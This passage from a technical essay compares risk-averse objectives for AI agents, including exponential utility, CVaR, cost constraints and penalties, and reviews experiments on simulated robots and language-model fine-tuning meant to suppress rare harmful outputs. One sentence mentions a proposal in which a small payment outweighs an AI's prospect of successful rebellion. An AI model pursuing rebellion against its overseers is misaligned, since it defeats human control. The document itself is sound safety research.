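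An exponential agent rejects a given bet at every level of wealth or at none, so it fully meets the condition. If λ is above about 0.0009 per dollar, the agent rejects the $100/$110 bet, and it also rejects any bet with an even chance of losing $770, however large the prize. In an earlier example that Rabin credits to Hansson, an exponential agent that is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $0 or $21 prefers the $7 to any lottery with less than about a 40% chance of winning.

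At the coefficient of 0.01 in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, a 0.1% chance of losing $700 outweighs a 99.9% chance of winning a million. Another trait statement in that paper describes an agent that never gives up "a plainly good bet" to remove a tiny chance of loss, but an agent that follows the formula sometimes will. Thornley and MacAskill accept this indifference to vast prizes because it lets a small payment outweigh the prospect of a successful rebellion. For everyday tasks the indifference is a defect, since a λ that gives sensible caution about losses of $10 gives extreme caution about losses of $10,000.

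Rabin's argument assumes that the agent agrees the chances are even. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that the absurd conclusions no longer follow. If the agent forms its own probabilities, rejecting one gamble commits it only to rejecting gambles that are unambiguously worse. A trained agent that refuses a small bet may therefore have pessimistic beliefs rather than a sharply curved utility. This doesn't help designers who choose the utility themselves, because they already know its curve.

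A utility with a single fixed kink mostly avoids the problem, because the agent rejects small favourable bets only near the kink and is risk-neutral further below it. So this utility can't make the agent cautious about small bets everywhere.

### The calibration problem beyond expected utility

Under CVaR, an agent can reject a small bet without having to reject favorable large ones, because multiplying every amount by the same positive factor never changes its choices. At α = 0.05, the $100/$110 bet has a CVaR of −$100, so the agent rejects it. The gamble with a 1-in-1,700 chance of losing $30,000 has a CVaR of about $988,000, so the agent accepts it. Safra and Segal likewise note that Yaari's theory allows strong aversion to small gambles together with a sensible attitude to large ones.

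But the same agent refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning a billion, because the tail that CVaR averages contains only the loss. In *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?*, Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues develop a second calibration critique that also covers theories that transform probabilities, including the dual theory. With a larger tail, a CVaR agent treats even bets more reasonably. At α = 0.75, it accepts any even bet that offers a gain more than twice the possible loss, so it still refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110.

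Many other alternatives to expected utility also imply that someone who refuses certain small gambles must refuse large ones that it would be absurd to refuse. Safra and Segal show this using the fact that a smooth valuation behaves like expected utility for small changes around any given gamble, with a "local" utility that may differ from gamble to gamble. They also assume some regularity, for example that each local utility becomes no more risk-averse as wealth rises, or that the local utilities become more risk-averse as the gamble improves. Several well-known theories satisfy such conditions, including some in which the value of a mix of two gambles always lies between the values of the two.

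This method doesn't cover rank-dependent theories, whose local utilities can have kinks. To cover them, we have to consider how the agent treats a small gamble when it already faces other risks. The published version, Safra and Segal (2008), extends the critique to general non-expected utility theories. According to *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024), the result is that an agent with a risk-averse and suitably smooth valuation must reject highly favourable large gambles if it rejects a small favourable gamble whatever other risks it faces.

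Mu and colleagues go further and show that, with enough other risk, hardly any agent can reject the small gamble. Their example is an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. Suppose the agent's other wealth has a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal one with thicker tails, and a standard deviation of at least $200. For every level of wealth, accepting the gamble then raises the chance of ending up above it, so any agent that prefers more money to less and takes its whole wealth into account must accept. With a normal distribution, their guarantee needs a much larger standard deviation, $3,318, and a minimum on the agent's wealth. A CVaR agent with α = 0.05 accepts once the standard deviation reaches about $230.

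This is consistent with the claim that unrelated risks never affect an exponential agent. The tails in Mu and colleagues' logistic example are so heavy that, if λ is high enough for the agent to reject the $10/$11 gamble in isolation, its expected disutility is infinite whether it accepts or not. The agent then doesn't rank accepting against rejecting, so the other risks have no ranking to change.

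Mu and colleagues conclude that people who reject such gambles must be judging each one in isolation, which economists call narrow framing. They cite a survey in which 71% of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or winning $550. A designer can build narrow framing into an agent by computing CVaR separately for each task. The agent then stays cautious about small stakes, but it may refuse many gambles individually that it would accept together. A penalty for a specific harm doesn't require narrow framing, because the expected penalty doesn't depend on how much the rest of the return varies.

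## When a penalty is not enough

An agent that is penalized for harm will still accept it if the reward is high enough. Suppose a robot can take a safe route with a reward of 5 or a risky one with a reward of 10, and the penalty for an injury is 500. The risky route is worth 10 − 500p on average, where p is the chance of an injury, so the robot refuses it if p is above 1%. If the reward for the risky route is 100 instead, the robot accepts any chance of injury up to 19%. To keep the limit at 1%, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 9,500. But with that penalty, the robot would refuse the risky route with a reward of 10 if the chance of injury were above about 0.05%.

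### A limit instead of a price

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step produces a cost as well as a reward, and the designer limits the cost instead of pricing it. The agent's problem is to

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where C is the total cost of a run and d is the limit. If an injury costs 1, nothing else has a cost, and a run has at most one injury, then d = 0.01 limits the chance of an injury to 1%.

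Algorithms usually solve this by going back to a penalty. They maximise E[G − κC], where the multiplier κ is the penalty per unit of cost and changes during training. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule, in which κ rises while the policy's expected cost is above d and falls while it is below, but never becomes negative.

Suppose the risky route has a 5% chance of injury and the limit is 1%. The best policy takes the risky route in one run out of five. The matching multiplier is the extra reward divided by the chance of injury, which is 5/0.05 = 100 if the route gives a reward of 10 and 95/0.05 = 1,900 if it gives 100. With that multiplier, the two routes have equal expected value after the penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't make the robot choose the right mix. With a slightly higher multiplier the robot never takes the risky route, and with a slightly lower one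 it always does.

Like the kink in the utility that matches CVaR, the multiplier has a suitable value for each environment, but the designer has to solve for that value again when the environment changes.

Skalse and Abate show that no single reward can express the limit in general. They rank every policy that meets the limit above every policy that breaks it, ordering the first group by return and the second by cost. No ordinary reward on the original states reproduces this ranking, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. This follows from a broader theorem that if one reward can reproduce a ranking based on several expected rewards, then a sum of those rewards with fixed weights can too.

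A fixed penalty for injury cannot always reproduce the ranking set by a limit on injury risk. For example, routes A, B and C have rewards of 5, 6 and 100, and injury chances of 0, 1% and 2%. Under a 1% limit, B ranks first, A second, and C last because it breaks the limit. No fixed penalty gives this ranking, because it would have to be below 100 to put B above A and above 4,750 to put A above C.

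A limit also violates the independence axiom. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot takes the safe route or chooses between the 6 and the 100. If it plans to choose the 100, its overall chance of injury is 1%, within the limit, and its average pay is 52.5. If it plans to choose the 6, its average pay is only 5.5. So the robot prefers the 100 before the toss, but if it reapplies the limit when it has to choose, it prefers the 6. It would pay up to 47 in advance to lock in the 100, so the same money pump works on it as on a CVaR agent. Fixing the multiplier at the start prevents this, just as fixing the kink does for CVaR.

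### Should the price of an injury change?

If an injury is as bad as some finite loss of reward, the penalty's behaviour in the two-route example is correct. A designer who considers an injury as bad as losing 500 should accept a 10% chance of one in return for 95. A larger benefit can justify more risk, so an ambulance may reasonably take risks that a parcel van should not.

Applying the same limit everywhere also gives up reward that the robot could get without more injuries. Suppose the robot makes 100 runs in an environment where the risky route gives a reward of 10 and 100 runs in one where it gives 100, with a 5% chance of injury and a 1% limit in both. It takes the risky route 20 times in each, for an extra reward of 20 × 5 + 20 × 95 = 2,000 and two expected injuries. If it took all 40 risks in the second environment, the extra reward would be 3,800 with the same two expected injuries.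 The limit is equivalent to a penalty of 100 per injury in the first environment and 1,900 in the second.

This reply assumes that the designer is entitled to trade injuries for pay. But a regulator may have set the limit, or the people at risk may receive none of the benefit. In such cases the limit isn't a mistaken estimate of how much pay would justify an injury, and a higher reward is no reason to exceed it.

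Designers also use limits because they find penalty weights hard to choose. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason limits on expected cost are becoming standard practice. But a limit still implies a penalty weight, which designers can read from the multiplier at the end of training. A designer who sees a multiplier of 1,900 can ask whether an injury should count for that much, and then relax or tighten the limit.

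Some designers may want even the smallest reduction in harm to outweigh any amount of reward. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward generally can't express this ranking either. Following the ranking would also stop most useful robots from moving, because moving nearly always carries some risk.

### Limits on average cost and on the worst runs

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still exceed it in most runs. Yang and colleagues give an example with two steps, in which moving earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, and staying still has neither. With a limit of 1.95 on the average cost, the multiplier method described above leads to an approximately optimal policy that moves with a probability of about 0.9 at each step. In 81% of runs it moves twice, at a cost of 2, which exceeds the limit by only 0.05.

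They therefore limit the average cost over the most costly α share of runs, which is CVaR with the sign reversed. With α = 0.1 and a limit of 1.95, an agent that always moves at least once can move twice in at most 9.5% of runs.

When a harm has only one possible size and its probability is below α, its CVaR is the expected harm divided by α, so limiting CVaR is equivalent to limiting the expected harm. For example, if an injury counts as a loss of 1, limiting CVaR to 0.2 at α = 0.05 is the same as limiting the chance of injury to 1%.

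Average limits and tail limits differ when harms vary in size. According to *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), standard constrained methods are neutral towards rare but catastrophic violations. A guaranteed cost of 1 and a 1% chance of a cost of 100 both meet an average limit of 1, but their averages over the worst 5% of outcomes (α = 0.05) are 1 and 20. If 100 already measures how bad the large harm is, the tail limit adds risk aversion. But many cost signals only count unsafe actions, so a fatal collision gets the same cost as a scratch. The direct remedy is to give the collision a higher cost.

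A designer can still reduce a tail limit to a penalty in one environment by searching for a threshold b on the total cost and a multiplier on the expected cost above b. The agent also needs a record of the cost so far, because the penalty begins only when the total passes b.

### Probabilities that may be wrong

A penalty works only as well as the agent's estimate of how likely the harm is. CVaR offers some protection against wrong estimates, which we can see from its dual form. As Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, state it,

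CVaR_α(G) = min over q of E[qG], where 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/α and E[q] = 1.

Here q multiplies the probability of each outcome. The worst choice of q multiplies the probabilities in the worst α share of outcomes by 1/α and sets the rest to zero, which leaves the average of that share.

CVaR is therefore a lower bound on the mean that holds even if the designer's probabilities are wrong, within a limit set by α. For example, the route that earns 10 and has a 1% chance of an accident that subtracts 100 has a CVaR of −10 at α = 0.05. Its mean would also be −10 if accidents happened 20% of the time. The true mean is at least −10 as long as no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as the designer believes.

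The guarantee doesn't cover an accident to which the model assigns zero probability, because 20 times zero is still zero. It also fails if an accident to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million happens once in a thousand runs, because the model is then wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the guarantee only covers errors up to a factor of 20.

Small errors can also compound into a large one over a run. If a disaster requires ten mishaps in a row, and each is twice as likely as the model's estimate, the disaster is 1,024 times as likely. To keep the total error within a factor of 20, each of the ten estimates can be too low by a factor of at most about 1.35.

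CVaR also gives extra weight to low returns that come from harmless variation, even when the designer knows the odds exactly. A designer who distrusts only the accident rate can use a larger penalty for accidents and leave the other probabilities alone. CVaR works better when the designer doesn't know which bad outcome the model underestimates, because it gives extra weight to whichever outcomes have the lowest returns.

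### Rewards that may be wrong

The dual form changes the probabilities but not the returns, so it can't correct errors in the returns. If a faulty scoring system gives a harmful outcome a high reward, that outcome falls outside the tail and CVaR gives it no weight. A penalty based on the same faulty score also fails. A limit on the harm helps if the harm has its own reliable cost signal. In the two-route example, the score of 100 might be an error, and a 1% limit would stop the robot from taking a 19% risk to collect it.

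CVaR also amplifies reward errors inside the tail. If the reward is too low by 10 in each of the worst 5% of runs, the mean falls by 0.5, but CVaR at α = 0.05 falls by 10.

Ni and Lai study this problem for an agent that learns its reward from human comparisons. In each run, a person compares what the agent did with a fixed alternative, and an adversary may reverse up to C of these answers. They bound the agent's regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best one. The part of the bound due to ordinary sampling grows as 1/√α, and the part due to reversed answers grows as C/α. Moving from the mean to CVaR at α = 0.05 therefore multiplies the first part by about 4.5 and the second by 20. These are upper bounds, so actual regret may grow more slowly. Their algorithm reduces the damage by giving less weight to the comparisons it is most uncertain about, and it had lower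 regret than an unweighted version under four kinds of attack.

Comparisons show which of two outcomes people prefer but not by how much, which is another weakness when harms are rare. Under the usual logistic model, a gap of 10 between two scores means people choose the better answer more than 99.99% of the time. An answer that everyone rejects as rude can therefore score as low as one that everyone rejects because it could kill somebody. A tail objective doesn't restore this information, so the designer has to supply it, for example with a separate harm signal and a deliberately chosen penalty.

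### Learning from harms that seldom happen

An agent learns little from even a correct penalty if the harm almost never occurs in training. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain that standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the language model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad answers and so has fewer chances to learn from them. Zhao and colleagues point out that even a one-in-a-million failure matters when a model answers billions of queries.

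A large penalty gives each rare example more influence but makes the average harder to estimate. With a penalty of 10,000 and a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is 1 per run, but the standard deviation is 100. Estimating the expected penalty with a standard error of 0.1 takes about a million runs.

Switching to CVaR doesn't produce more examples of the harm. The simplest method keeps the worst α share of runs and discards the rest, so at α = 0.05 the agent learns from 50 runs in every 1,000. If the harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 contain no example of it. From those batches, the agent learns only how to avoid low earnings. The part of Ni and Lai's bound due to ordinary sampling similarly implies that the agent needs 20 times as many runs for the same average regret.

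A better remedy is to change how training collects its examples. If a simulator can make the accident 100 times as common, the designer can count each one as one hundredth of an accident. The objective is still the ordinary mean with a penalty, but estimating the expected penalty to the same accuracy now takes about 10,000 runs instead of a million. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work on CVaR by Greenberg and co-authors also sought out bad conditions, but only where the designer could adjust the environment or calculate the right adjustment. With language models, the designer usually has no such control, so a second model has to learn to find the bad answers.

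### Experiments with simulated robots

The WCSAC algorithm adds a limit on tail costs to soft actor-critic, a standard method in which one network chooses actions and others estimate their long-term value. WCSAC also estimates the mean and variance of future costs. It assumes that costs follow a normal distribution and limits the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation (about 2.06 at α = 0.05). Yang and colleagues tested it on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, and report that it controlled risk better than methods that limit expected cost.

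The main baseline for WCSAC is SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the average cost. SAC-Lagrangian is close to a tuned penalty, because it adjusts its penalty until the average cost meets the limit. But for the same cost limit d, limiting the tail is stricter than limiting the average, so WCSAC should be safer even if its model of the tail adds nothing. A more informative test would tighten SAC-Lagrangian's limit until both methods earned the same reward, then compare their worst runs.

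The normal distribution is a poor model of rare harms. For a 0.1% chance of a cost of 100, it gives a tail average of 6.6 at α = 0.05, but the true value is 2. At α = 0.001, it gives 10.7 instead of 100. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version of their work that the approximation may underestimate the cost. They also tried estimating the quantiles of the cost directly, which made the agent more conservative and worked very well in complex environments. More recent algorithms, such as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026), also combine quantile estimates with CVaR.

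Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, put the limit on the return itself. Their algorithm, CPPO, builds on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. It maximises the mean return while keeping the return's CVaR above a threshold that changes during training. They trained ten agents with each method on five simulated walking and swimming tasks. PG-CMDP is an earlier method based on CVaR. The table gives the mean return and the standard deviation across agents.

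| Task | PPO | CPPO | PG-CMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 | 7 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 | 929 ± 563 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 | 597 ± 220 |
| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 | 55 ± 19 |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 | 1,039 ± 21 |

CPPO has the highest mean on every task, but its lead over PPO is large compared with the variation between agents only on Swimmer. A limit on CVaR can't raise the highest achievable mean, since it only rules policies out. CPPO's lead must therefore come from how the agents learned, and Ying and colleagues suggest that penalizing poor runs helps learning. PG-CMDP's low scores show that the training method can matter much more than the choice of tail objective.

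They then changed the robots' mass or added noise to their observations. CPPO held up better than the other methods, especially on Swimmer and Hopper. To explain such results, they prove a bound on how much performance can change when the environment does. The bound is proportional to the gap between the values of the best and worst states. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% change in the transition probabilities, it allows performance to change by about twice that gap, so it guarantees little. The experiments include no penalty baseline, so we can't tell whether a well-chosen penalty for falling over would have worked as well.

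### Experiments with language models

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to maximise the average score its answers get from a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) object that good answers can offset toxic ones in this average. Their method, RA-RLHF, ranks sampled answers by score and trains on the lowest. They report that, on three text-generation tasks with GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it avoided toxic or negative text better than ordinary RLHF and also did better across all prompts. Ordinary RLHF leaves the scores unchanged, so this comparison doesn't test RA-RLHF against a tuned penalty.

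Others have kept the average but added a limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then search for a language model that meets a safety constraint with high confidence. On three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, their method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. The confidence guarantee addresses the risk that an unsafe model looks safe because data are limited, a risk that CVaR at a fixed α doesn't address.

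Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed numbers on RA-RLHF in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained separate copies of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at different levels of α and measured the CVaR of each copy's scores at other levels. The three tasks were avoiding harmful answers, continuing film reviews positively, and avoiding toxic text. Higher scores are better on all three.

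| α in training | Harm, α = 0.2 | Harm, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 | Toxicity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 | −0.174 | −0.083 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |

Training on a smaller tail improved the worst fifth of answers on all three tasks. On film reviews, it seems to have lowered the scores at α = 0.8, as we would expect from a trade-off, although the difference is small compared with the variation between the five training runs. On harm, the copy trained at 0.1 did better at both levels than the copy trained at 0.9. A nearly optimal policy trained at 0.9 should do well at 0.8, so this result again suggests that focusing on bad answers helped the model learn. These scores leave out the training objective's penalty for drifting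 from the original model, so differences in drift may explain part of the gap.

Liu and colleagues' method uses the kinked utility. A second network predicts where the kink should be for each prompt and each α, and the language model trains on the resulting utility of each answer's score. When trained separately for each α, the method usually did better than RA-RLHF, which selects the lowest scores. So reducing the objective to a concave utility is useful in practice as well as in theory, provided the kink's position can change.

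They also trained one model that takes α as an input. On the harm task, it scored 8.54 at α = 0.2 and 9.19 at α = 0.8, neither of which was used in training. Separate RA-RLHF models trained for those levels scored 8.58 and 9.21. This is compatible with Godbout and Durand's advice to train a separate policy for each starting level, because the model always receives the starting α and can act as a different policy for each one while sharing most of its parameters.

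The study includes no expected-cost baseline, and no penalty baseline that keeps the average but lowers the scores of harmful answers. The copy trained at α = 0.9 comes closest to ordinary average training. Liu and colleagues evaluated the answers with learned scoring models, which they describe as imperfect substitutes for human judgment. As a check, they had a different language model judge the answers, and the single model again performed about as well as the separately trained ones.

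The study by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to a test against a penalty. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce low-scoring answers, then lowers the main model's probability of giving those answers, alongside ordinary training on the average score. The version they tested weights each answer in proportion to its probability times exp(−λr), where r is its score. Lowering probabilities in proportion to these weights is the same as raising the entropic risk measure of the score. For each prompt, RePULSe therefore maximises the average score plus a multiple of the entropic risk measure.

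One of Zhao and colleagues' baselines uses ordinary sampling but subtracts from the score an exponential penalty that grows as the score falls. This is a concave utility of the final score, and they tried several versions of it. Another baseline uses the same weights as RePULSe but samples from the main model instead of the second model, so comparing it with RePULSe shows how much the second model contributes.

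In a small test, the model DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, or word fragments, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Standard training reduced this probability quickly at first, then barely further. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, and the two methods' average scores were almost the same.

They then used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke bad answers. All methods drew the same number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model only half as often. They compared methods by their average return, which includes a penalty for drift, and by how often an answer scored below a very low threshold. When bad answers were already rare, RePULSe achieved a better combination of the two than either baseline. The conclusion was similar when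 they measured the CVaR of the scores instead. Attacks that search for harmful prompts also seemed to succeed less often, although this test used only ten prompts.

These results are better evidence for RePULSe's way of finding bad answers than for any particular attitude to risk. Reshaping the score worked less well because a penalty has no direct effect on answers that the model doesn't sample. But RePULSe's advantage depended on training being nearly complete. A weaker penalty for drift slowed training, and baselines that made twice as many updates then did better than RePULSe.
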